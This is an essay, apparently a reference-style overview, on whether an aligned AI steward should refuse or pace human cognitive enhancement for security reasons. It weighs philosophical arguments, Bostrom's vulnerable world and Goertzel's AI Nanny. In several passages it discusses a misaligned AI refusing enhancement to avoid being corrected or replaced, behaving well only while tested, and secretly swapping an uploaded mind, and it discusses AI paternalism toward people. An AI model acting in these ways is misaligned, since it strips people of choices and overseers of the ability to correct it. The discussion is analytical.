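# Security reasons an aligned AI might withhold or pace human enhancement

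## What human enhancement under an AI steward would mean

Human enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities well above their natural level through drugs, implants or genetic changes, or by running the mind on a computer. Suppose a very capable AI cares about people and holds great power over their affairs, and someone asks it for a tenfold gain in reasoning speed and memory. The AI could provide this but refuses, explaining that people with such minds would endanger everyone else.

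An AI's refusal to enhance someone could be prudent, and it could also be a way of staying in charge. To judge the refusal, we need to know what the person is asking for, what kind of system the AI is, and what harm it says it wants to prevent.

### The routes to enhancement

Nobody can yet make a person ten times better at intellectual work. Drugs are the most familiar route to enhancement. Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) make more dopamine and noradrenaline available in the brain, and laboratory studies fairly consistently find gains in working memory and processing speed. Those gains may not carry over to ordinary intellectual work. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports an experiment in which 75 healthy students studied four short texts and sat an exam on them the next day. One group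 took 20 mg of the drug before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took a placebo on both days. The average grade was 6.4 out of 10 on placebo, 6.6 with the drug before studying and 7.0 with the drug before the exam, differences that could easily be chance. With about 25 students per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but not a tenfold one.

Brain implants use electrodes in or on the brain to send its signals to a computer. The 2025 systematic review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* counted only 80 individual users in the research literature. In one of the best recent results, a person with ALS, a paralysing disease, typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements. Able-bodied people of the same age text at about 27 words a minute, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental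 brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. This helps the user a great deal, but it restores an ability that most people already have and does not improve reasoning or memory.

Genetic methods act on embryos, so they might produce a cleverer child but could do nothing for the adult who made the request. Companies already sell embryo selection, which ranks a couple's IVF embryos by adding up thousands of small genetic effects. Such scores predict only about 10% of a trait on average, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). One company's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, which even at face value is within the ordinary human range (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, November 2026). Editing an embryo's genes could in principle go further. A Columbia University team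 reported unusually accurate edits in June 2026, but its leader, Dieter Egli, does not consider the technique ready for reproductive use (D'Agostino, *Optimized Offspring*, 2026).

The last route is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind as a computer program. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but no method has recorded every pulse of every neuron in any animal's brain (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), considers fly-scale emulation possible within the decade for low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

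Uploading is the furthest off of the enhancements, and it matters most to the security debate. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling very capable AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) judge it the most promising form of enhancement because an uploaded mind could take full advantage of faster hardware, while a partly biological one would still be limited by the speed of its neurons. An uploaded person could also copy themselves and experiment on the copies. For such a person, a tenfold gain in speed might be one of the easier enhancements to get.

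*AI as IA* (2025) separates the use of AI as an aid from enhancement proper, which alters the person's own cognitive functioning. The difference is large for security because an AI assistant can decide whether to help with each request, while an enhanced person keeps the ability and can use it without asking again.

### What a steward would be

The steward in the example is an AI that is much more capable than people, holds decisive power, and uses it for their good. No such AI exists, and nobody has shown how to build one. A steward would have to be aligned, meaning its goals match what is good for people. A misaligned AI has other goals, even if it claims otherwise.

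The philosophers Price and Vold see two problems with such an AI, which they call "getting started" and "destination". The first is specifying the AI's goals well enough that it looks for the right thing, which is hard when people disagree about what that is. The second remains even if the first is solved. People who put themselves in the hands of moral guides and gatekeepers may lose their autonomy, and Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". They give the smaller, present-day example of an AI that allocates resources in a health system. It might allocate them more fairly than people can, but it would also take away some of the discretion that senior doctors now have. A steward that refuses enhancement takes away a much larger choice, that of what kind of mind to have.

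Price and Vold also point out that losing a freedom is not always bad. Few people miss the freedom to keep slaves, for example. So a steward is not wrong merely because it restricts people, and much depends on its reasons.

### Three security reasons

A security reason is a reason to restrict someone because of the harm they could do to others. A steward could offer three such reasons.

The most obvious security concern is destructive power. A person who reasons ten times faster and forgets far less could master several sciences and use them to develop a weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy note more generally that raising humanity's capacity to solve problems also makes dangerous technologies easier to develop. Even if the person asking for enhancement intends no harm, the steward has to consider everyone who would ask next, and some writers hold that a single attacker can do more damage than many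 defenders can prevent.

Enhanced people might also escape accountability, because others might be unable to detect what they did, understand it, or impose a consequence. Someone thinking at ten times the normal speed could do fifty days' worth of planning in five, and an investigator of ordinary ability would have to reconstruct a scheme that no ordinary person could have devised. Uploading makes this problem worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a research team that uploads itself and runs far faster than the rest of humanity, and conclude that its members would have to be extremely trustworthy because of how much power they might wield. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, but also as mostly aligned.

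Enhanced people might also remove safeguards, which are the rules, monitors and barriers that the steward maintains to prevent catastrophe, such as a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. They might find a way around a safeguard, disable it, or persuade everyone else to abolish it. They could do this without ill will, sincerely believing that the safeguard was a mistake, and they might be right. But its removal would also give an opening to the few people who were waiting to exploit its absence.

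These reasons depend on different facts, so a steward could have one without the others. Destructive power depends on the enhanced person's absolute ability. Accountability depends on the gap in ability between that person and the people who investigate them, so it would suffer less if the investigators were enhanced too. The threat to safeguards depends largely on the gap between the enhanced person and the steward. A steward that remains far more capable than enhanced people can probably maintain its safeguards against them, so it would need a further argument to rely on this reason.

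### Reasons of other kinds

Security reasons are easy to confuse with paternalist ones, which concern the harm people could do to themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over more and more of their skills to non-conscious add-on modules until they no longer experienced anything. A steward that refused someone the tenfold gain to spare them that fate would be acting for a paternalist reason.

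Ordinary medical risk is another, separate reason to withhold enhancement. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds the safety evidence on implants fragmented, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Any careful doctor might decline to operate on a healthy person for that reason. This objection is to the current state of the procedure, so it would fade as the procedure improved, and a far more capable AI could presumably improve it quickly.

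Informed consent helps to distinguish security reasons for withholding an enhancement from reasons that concern the person's own good. A person who understands the surgical risk can accept it, and on most liberal views can also accept a risk to their own future happiness. A steward that still refuses for the person's own sake is therefore overriding a choice about that person's life. The person's consent cannot answer a security reason in the same way, because the people at risk are third parties who have not consented.

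The categories overlap at the edges. Bostrom's modules would give their users a competitive advantage, and people who refused them might lose out to people who accepted, so a private gamble could come to put pressure on everyone. A steward might fairly cite both kinds of reason in such a case, but it should say which one it is relying on for a given restriction, since they justify different restrictions. Concern for the person's own good supports warnings, counselling and perhaps a waiting period, but it gives little support to permanent surveillance afterwards.

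### What the steward could do instead of refusing

Withholding means refusing enhancement without saying when or on what condition the refusal will end. Pacing means allowing it in stages, at a limited speed or on stated conditions. The steward might offer a doubling now and the rest after five years without incident, or the full gain at once if the person accepts monitoring. A delay can be either. "Not before the new screening system works" is pacing, provided that somebody other than the steward can tell whether the system works, whereas "not until humanity is ready" is withholding unless the steward also says what readiness consists of.

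The steward could also grant the full tenfold gain and guard against harmful acts. It would not limit the person's mind, but would guard the laboratories, materials and computer systems that a clever person could use to hurt others. Most human law works this way. States control access to plutonium, for example, but do not cap anyone's intelligence. Whether this approach could work against people ten times faster than any criminal in history is disputed, and depends partly on how much of the danger comes from acts that a steward could foresee.

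### Why a refusal is hard to judge

A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in charge would also refuse to enhance people. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Greatly enhanced people would be the most likely to notice that something was wrong with the AI and to be able to do something about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe enhancement as a proposed defence against AI because it would give humans and machines a level playing field. A misaligned AI could justify its refusal by citing weapons, accountability and safeguards, just as an honest steward would.

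An AI's refusal to enhance people is evidence of misalignment only to the extent that an aligned AI would have been more likely than a misaligned one to agree. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people begin 90% confident that their AI is aligned, and that an aligned AI would refuse the request half the time while a misaligned one would always refuse. After a refusal, their confidence should fall to about 82% (0.45 divided by 0.55). If an aligned AI would also always refuse, their confidence should stay at 90%.

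Agreeing to enhance someone would not prove that an AI was aligned, either. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI with the wrong goals could behave well while people were testing it. They also note that an attacker who seized the hardware running an uploaded mind could replace that mind with a copy of one loyal to the attacker. A misaligned AI might therefore grant a request for enhancement and secretly replace the person with a different mind.

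A person who is refused enhancement cannot easily judge whether the refusal is justified. The steward's forecast of what enhanced people would do may rest on reasoning that no unenhanced person can follow, and the steward has withheld the ability to follow it. Refusing enhancement for security reasons also carries a security risk, because enhanced people might solve problems that threaten everyone, including a flaw in the steward.

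There are four positions on what a steward should do. The first is that it should withhold enhancement, because a few enhanced people could destroy what everyone else would be unable to protect. The second is that it should allow enhancement in stages and on conditions, so that trust and protective measures have time to catch up. The third is that it should leave enhancement unrestricted and restrain only harmful acts. The fourth, and most sceptical, is that no steward, however kind, should have the power to refuse enhancement, because people who live under a power that can interfere with them at will are already unfree.

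## The case for withholding: destruction is easier than protection

Two philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, published the main argument for withholding enhancement in 2008. They were writing about a world without a steward, and they call such enhancement "cognitive" to distinguish it from moral enhancement, which means strengthening altruism, fairness or self-control by biomedical or other technical means. Their fear is that people will become much cleverer without becoming any better. The bioethicist John Harris, who disputes most of the argument, quotes its five claims in full (Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*). In short, they are:

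1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress puts the power to harm millions within reach of small groups and even single people, and cognitive enhancement would speed that progress.
3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want such harm unless moral enhancement reaches nearly everyone.
4. Nobody can yet provide moral enhancement on that scale, and nobody is likely to soon.
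5. So scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still, until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

The words "in one respect" limit the conclusion, because they leave open whether the benefits of science outweigh the danger. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) go further and speculate that technology has been bad on balance since people gained the means to end all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Yet they say they do not want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because it might help scientists find moral enhancement in time. A steward that cited their argument to justify a refusal would therefore need the further premise that nothing short of refusal can contain the danger.

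### Why harm might be easier than help

In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes. Persson and Savulescu remarked that hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save 32 lives that quickly. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccines can save far more people, and a permanent measure such as the eradication of smallpox keeps saving lives every year.

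Persson and Savulescu reply that people have more chances to do harm than to prevent it. Any driver could drive into a crowd today, but very few will ever be in a position to save a crowd from a threat. They add that protection can also take more effort. The World Health Organization's smallpox campaign ran for ten years and had to cover every country, whereas spreading the disease takes so little medical knowledge that English colonists did it with infected blankets.

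A more general argument is that destroying life is easier than protecting it. A human life depends on countless conditions, and like a house of cards, it can be brought down by removing any one of them, while preserving it means keeping them all in place. Likewise, someone might permanently end all life on Earth, but nobody could guarantee that it will continue forever.

The comparison that matters for a steward is between attack and protection. Rescuers are rarely in the right place because they are ordinary people who happen to be nearby, but a steward that monitored every laboratory would be there far more often. The house of cards argument is harder to answer, because an attacker can choose any one card while a defender has to guard them all. Persson and Savulescu point out that a world fully vaccinated against smallpox would still be open to attack with another virus.

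### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) illustrates how bad this imbalance could become by imagining that a nuclear weapon could be made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

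In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. If governments closed physics departments, the people shut out would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but too much of both would remain. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity avoided this because, by luck, physics made nuclear weapons hard to build.

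The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

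- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who are preparing a crime.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems that require states to cooperate, especially where their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few actors the apocalyptic residual. Deterrence does not work on them, so their number matters even if all of them would certainly be caught afterwards. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

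The danger depends on how much damage an attack does and how much work it takes. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Enhancement reduces the work. If all the work were thinking, one person with a tenfold cognitive gain could finish the five-person, year-long project in about six months. Enhancement could therefore make the world vulnerable to a technology that was previously safe to leave freely available.

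### What changes when a steward can police the world

A steward with decisive power could remove two of the three features of the default condition, by policing individuals and by making states cooperate. In Bostrom's sketch of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. If it cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output. Bostrom concludes that such surveillance, combined with effective global governance, would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology.

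This is a problem for using the hypothesis to support withholding, because if the steward can already stop attacks, it seems to have no need to limit anyone's cognitive enhancement.

The best answer is that enhancement could make the policing ineffective. Bostrom notes that whether the police can stop an attack depends on how long it takes to carry out, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. An enhanced attacker could work faster, do more of the design in their head, and disguise the rest as medical research. But even a very clever attacker needs equipment and materials to make a pathogen, and the steward may be so far ahead that a tenfold gain in human ability would hardly narrow the gap. Withholding therefore makes most sense when an enhancement would bring people close to the steward's level or help with attacks that need little physical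 preparation.

A defender of withholding must also answer Bostrom's doubts about relinquishing technology. Stopping technological development would require a near-halt to invention everywhere, and he considers the resulting stagnation a catastrophe in itself. A steward could avoid much of that stagnation by continuing to invent and sharing the results. Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For enhancement, this would mean building the vaccines, filters and detectors first. That supports a delay, but only until the protection is ready.

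### How 80 people could endanger 8 billion

Protection matters because small individual chances of a successful attack can add up to a large overall risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that all 8 billion people on Earth are enhanced and that 1 in 100 million, or 80 people, wants to destroy civilisation. If each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding in any given year, the chance that all 80 fail that year is 0.99^80, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%.

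But the defenders are enhanced too. If their work cuts each attacker's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.01%, the overall yearly chance falls to about 0.8%. The table shows what happens when the number of attackers also changes.

| People who want to destroy civilisation | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance | Yearly risk if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 0.4% |
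| 80 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 8,000 | almost 100% | 55% |

Only the attackers' chance of success changes in the original example, so it determines the result. Cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold would help just as much, because at low levels the risk is roughly the number of attackers multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The figure of 0.8% may be too low, because Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a population of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. With that many, even the strong defence leaves a yearly risk of 55%, as the bottom row shows. Even a risk of 0.8% a year adds up to about 55% over a century.

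The dispute is therefore about whether enhancing everyone would raise or lower each attacker's chance of success. The house-of-cards analogy suggests it would rise, since attackers need to find only one weakness. But defenders would outnumber attackers by about 100 million to one, could pool their work, and would have the steward's help. Their numbers would help only where a defence is possible, however. Eight billion brilliant people could probably design a vaccine quickly, but they might find no way to stop a nuclear explosion from destroying a city.

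The table also assumes that a single success is enough and that everyone knows how likely it is. Under those assumptions, halving the number of attackers from 80 to 40 cuts the risk by about two-fifths. Bostrom expects a halving in practice to cut it by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. Ending civilisation might take thousands of attackers or just one, and a halving helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That gap spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required could lie anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in the gap is about 5% to 10%. This gives a steward reason to doubt any scheme that would stop only some of the dangerous people, such as imperfect screening for dangerous traits.

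The number of attackers might also depend on what the steward does. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule helps create members of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the mechanism is plausible. If resentment of a steward that withholds enhancement and watches everyone closely raised the number of would-be destroyers from 80 to 800, it would cancel a tenfold improvement in protection.

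Enhancement might also increase the number of people willing to cause mass harm. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that enhanced people would become too different from everyone else to empathise with them. That danger is greatest when only a few people are enhanced, and it would largely disappear if everyone were. The calculation assumes that enhancement doesn't change people's motives, which the data on intelligence and violence may or may not support.

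### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post responding to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups do more and more damage, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found assault rifles and nuclear weapons about equal. Sandberg added that the heavier weapons need large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

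Kelly's claim looks too strong. As Persson and Savulescu point out, a pilot can kill hundreds of people, and no one had that job two centuries ago. But Sandberg's finding is a real problem for the premise that science steadily gives individuals more power to do harm, because such a trend ought to show up somewhere.

However, small groups may have done limited damage because powerful weapons need large teams. If so, enhancement could remove that limit. An uploaded person who made a hundred copies of themselves would have a skilled team that shared their aims and was unlikely to inform on them. In past data, a lone attacker had one ordinary mind, so the data are weak evidence about this case.

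Hanson's other objection applies more directly to a steward. Citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", he worries about basing policy on extreme but unlikely scenarios, because equally extreme ones may support the opposite policy. Bostrom himself says that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might end political progress. The equivalent risk for a steward that withholds enhancement is that its own goals have a hidden flaw that nobody else is clever enough to notice. The possibility of 80 destroyers therefore cannot settle the question. A defender of withholding has to argue that disaster is more likely to come from the destroyers than from a flawed steward whose subjects cannot correct it.

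### Can people become cleverer without becoming better?

Persson and Savulescu treat intelligence and goodness as things that technology could improve separately. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, deny that the two can be separated so neatly. They describe Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than most people but can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. They think Derek's mind is not flourishing, despite his knowledge, because he lacks wisdom. Aiming to improve a mind therefore partly means aiming to make it wiser. Wisdom is also a moral good, since nearly everyone who writes about it holds that a wise person cannot be wicked.

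They make the same connection in the other direction. Moral improvement involves emotions such as compassion, gratitude and justified anger, and many philosophers hold that emotions are or contain judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, is in part judging that they have done wrong. If so, improving people's moral emotions requires improving some of their thinking too.

This may be right about what enhancement should aim for, but it does little to reduce the danger. A technology could make someone's mind ten times faster without making it any wiser. That person could still design a pathogen, even if we might not say their mind was truly flourishing. Carter and Gordon themselves reject the view that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu add that greater understanding would not fix weakness of will, since people often know what is right and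 fail to do it.

The practical advice Carter and Gordon draw from their argument is more convincing. They recommend setting aside the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and asking what each enhancement would do, such as whether it would lead people to treat one another better or worse, or make destructive technology more likely. A steward that asked these questions would have little reason to refuse a treatment that made people better at understanding how others feel, even though it improves the mind. It would have much more reason to hesitate over one that let a person run a hundred copies of themselves. So even if the case for withholding succeeds, it does not justify refusing every enhancement.

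### Does withholding block its own remedy?

If people are not good enough to be trusted with greater intelligence, the obvious remedy is to make them morally better. Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that withholding cognitive enhancement for fear of a malicious few would put this remedy out of reach, because biomedical moral enhancement requires major scientific advances and cognitive enhancement is a likely way to get them.

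Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and say it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people whose lives are already good. For people with disease, disability or failing crops, it could be very large. Refusing enhancement might also endanger humanity's survival, if people needed better minds to deal with something like climate change. Harris adds that every day of delay would bring more deaths that faster science could have prevented. He also points out that catastrophes can come from incompetence as well as malice, and that greater intelligence should make people less incompetent.

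To include this loss in the earlier calculation, suppose that dangers other than deliberate attack carry a 2% yearly risk of ending civilisation, and that enhanced people could halve it. If enhancement also added the 0.8% risk from attackers, the total would fall slightly, from 2% to about 1.8%. With the weaker defence, which carries a 55% risk, enhancement would still be a disaster. So the benefits Fenton describes can outweigh the danger only if protection is already good.

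Persson and Savulescu accept that moral enhancement depends on further science. They see no need to choose between cognitive and moral enhancement, and ask why people cannot use cognitive enhancement to speed up research and direct some of that research towards moral enhancement. *The current debate*, an article on the exchange, argues that their direct reply to Fenton left this objection unanswered, and proposes developing the two kinds of enhancement together.

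In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), Gordon and Ragonese propose a more detailed solution, which begins by enhancing only researchers who work on moral enhancement, after psychological checks. Once the researchers had found a safe and effective treatment, anyone could have it, and those who accepted it could have cognitive enhancement too. Gordon and Ragonese admit that a dangerous person might get into the first group, or that the technology might leak to the public, but they consider these risks smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

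The invented figures support them on the first of these risks. If 1 person in 100 million wants to destroy civilisation, the chance that a random group of 1,000 researchers includes one is about 1 in 100,000. Even with Bostrom's figure of one in a million, the chance is only about 1 in 1,000. Leaks are more worrying, because a secret that spread to the whole population would reach all 80 attackers.

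### If the steward does the science itself

Fenton, Harris, and Gordon and Ragonese all assume that human beings have to do the research. A steward much more capable than people could look for moral enhancement, cure diseases and work on the climate for them, without enhancing anyone. Unenhanced people would then lose much less by waiting, and Fenton's objection would be much weaker. They would still lose enhancement itself, which many people might want for its own sake.

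But the same assumption weakens the case for withholding. Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on moral enhancement being a long way off. If the steward is a good enough scientist to make enhanced human researchers unnecessary, it may also be able to develop moral enhancement fairly soon. It could then offer both treatments together, as in the second stage of Gordon and Ragonese's proposal. Persson and Savulescu thought that moral enhancement would have to reach everyone and should be compulsory if it were ever safe. A steward that controlled access to cognitive enhancement would need to require moral enhancement only of the people who wanted cognitive enhancement. If the moral treatment worked on 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers, the 80 attackers would fall to an average of fewer than one, and the yearly risk to about 0.8%, even without better defences.

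The steward might try and fail. If the problem was just too hard for it, Fenton's objection would apply again, because a few enhanced researchers might see something it had missed. Permanent withholding is easiest to defend if moral enhancement is impossible for anyone and protection cannot be made good enough. A steward that refused on those grounds would be making a very strong claim about the limits of science, and it would need to explain how it knew this.

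If the steward succeeded, someone would still have to check the treatment. Unenhanced scientists might be unable to tell a drug that made people kinder from one that made them more obedient to the steward, because the effects could look much the same from outside. That would be a reason to enhance a small group of people first, even if the steward could do all the research alone, so that they could examine the treatment before anyone else took it.

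## The case for pacing: enhancement in stages and on conditions

Enhancing a small group first, so that its members can check a treatment, is already a form of pacing. People who favour pacing think the danger of enhancement comes mainly from how fast and in what order it happens. A tenfold gain for 8 billion people next year might end in disaster, while the same gain might be fairly safe if it came over several decades and after better defences. Supporters of pacing therefore have to explain what the waiting is for and how to tell whether it has worked.

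### Power that outruns moral judgement

One argument for pacing is that people need time to grow into their power. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that even an aligned AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development would not keep up. He compares human values to a machine-learning system, which learns from examples and works well on similar cases but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night, a problem engineers call distributional shift. Someone looking for weaknesses can also often find a tiny change to a picture that makes the program give a wrong answer with high confidence. Engineers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

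Human values also developed within a limited range of situations. A comparison with machine learning persuaded Wei Dai that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in many of the situations around it. He had previously thought of moral failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare and odd cases. Someone who could run a hundred copies of themselves would be well outside that small region. They would have to decide whether one copy's promise binds the others, and whether a hundred copies should have a hundred votes.

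An AI could do this damage while trying to help. It might offer pleasures that people cannot resist, or answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. If it searched widely for whatever people would like most, some of the options they liked most would be ones that fooled them, so it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples.

Wei Dai's argument widens the security problem for a steward because it applies to anyone, whereas Persson and Savulescu worried about the few people who already want to do great harm. Suppose sudden enhancement led one decent person in a million to conclude, after sincere reflection, that destroying civilisation was justified. That would add 8,000 people to the 80 would-be destroyers in the earlier example. If those 8,000 would have kept their judgement under a slower programme, nearly all of the danger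 would be due to the speed of enhancement.

Human reasoning may be more robust than the comparison suggests. People use explicit argument in science and law, far from the conditions in which their ancestors evolved, and it often works. They can also notice when an argument and a gut feeling disagree, and stop to think. Wei Dai accepts that this check exists but doubts it would survive strong pressure, since reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction. He suggests that cults and Nazism are cases where ordinary human persuaders overcame this check.

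Another objection is that a far more capable AI would foresee the problem and avoid it. Wei Dai replies that it might foresee the problem and still be unable to avoid it. If its user's values didn't clearly settle a choice, it could ask the user, but the way it asked might corrupt those values. A cautious AI might be unable to act, or might make many poor choices because they seemed safe. Pacing partly addresses this because, if each step is small, people can judge the next one from a position they still understand, which makes their answer more reliable.

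Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in reply that some situations make people behave badly, and that good deliberation is much harder than manipulation. He doubted that the comparison with machine learning adds much beyond this, because the details of the problem and the available solutions seem quite different. In the comments on Christiano's later essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Wei Dai guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate well. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10% through failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones.

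Neither figure rests on much evidence. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread and permanent decline in people's standards of reasoning. Wei Dai conceded that direct evidence about the far future is hard to get, but pointed to what he regards as severe decline already under way. He also suggested that standards of argument may drift as fashions do, because people use beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal things about themselves.

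The disagreement between Christiano and Wei Dai affects what a steward should slow down. Christiano's main worry about the easier failures is that people will make a mistaken view permanent. This would be a form of value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. He therefore leans towards "paternalistic" limits on some kinds of binding commitment. A steward that shared his view could raise people's abilities fairly quickly but forbid, for instance, edits to their own minds that would stop them from ever reconsidering a belief. A steward that shared Wei Dai's view would want to slow the gain in ability too.

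### Powers handed over and powers grown into

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI, thinks it matters where a power comes from. His example comes from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines serve a society that permits every peaceful activity. On the day the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father warns him about the godlike powers he is about to receive. Phaethon will be tempted to cut out his human weaknesses by mental surgery, or to indulge them until they destroy him. Nobody may stop him, or restore his sanity against his will afterwards.

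Yudkowsky calls such gifts devil's offers. In his view the machines expose people to temptations they would hardly have met through their own efforts. He would prefer a world in which people who wanted to alter their brains had to study neuroscience until they could do it themselves, in the hope that anyone clever enough to do it would by then know better. He thinks people should get less outside help with more dangerous powers, so that they do their own engineering for a dangerous one and their own science as well for a very dangerous one. An AI in charge of the world might even be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields.

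Yudkowsky finds it harder to justify forbidding people to use abilities they have already developed than declining to offer them new ones. Letting people buy and sell dangerous powers falls in between. He compares a steward that declines to make an offer to gravity, which nobody considers tyrannical for not letting them float into space. People can still build a spaceship if they study hard, and the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could build one out of string and cardboard. The comparison is too favorable to the steward, which, unlike gravity, could hide the textbooks people need. Yudkowsky admits that some of these ideas are closer to science fiction plots than to policy.

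Phaethon's father argues mostly on paternalist grounds. He fears that his son will ruin himself, and the society in the novel already forbids Phaethon to hurt anyone else. Two parts of the argument also apply to security. Slow learning gives other people time to notice what someone is doing, because years of laboratory work usually involve teachers, colleagues and equipment orders. It also filters out people who act on impulse, since few people stay in a murderous rage for years.

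The hope that greater intelligence will bring restraint applies poorly to people who want to cause harm. Someone who understands brain surgery has a selfish reason not to botch an operation on themselves. That reason doesn't restrain a person who wants to kill everyone with a pathogen, and studying pathogens further only makes them more competent.

Enhancement also weakens the barrier that difficulty puts around dangerous knowledge, because a much faster thinker would need far less time to study. A steward that relied on this barrier would therefore need to apply Yudkowsky's rule to enhancement itself, letting human scientists work out how to make better minds rather than handing them out. Enhancement would then advance only as fast as human research, and the first to benefit would be the best researchers and whoever paid them, who are not obviously the safest people to enhance first.

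### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed slowing technological development as a whole. He doubted that anyone knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly, and he thought people would soon be able to do enormous damage with few resources. He therefore suggested building a more modest AI to protect humanity from itself temporarily, as a nanny looks after children until they grow up.

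The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it goals along these lines:

- It should not change its goals or rapidly change its own intelligence.
- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods.
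- It should prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.
- It should hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

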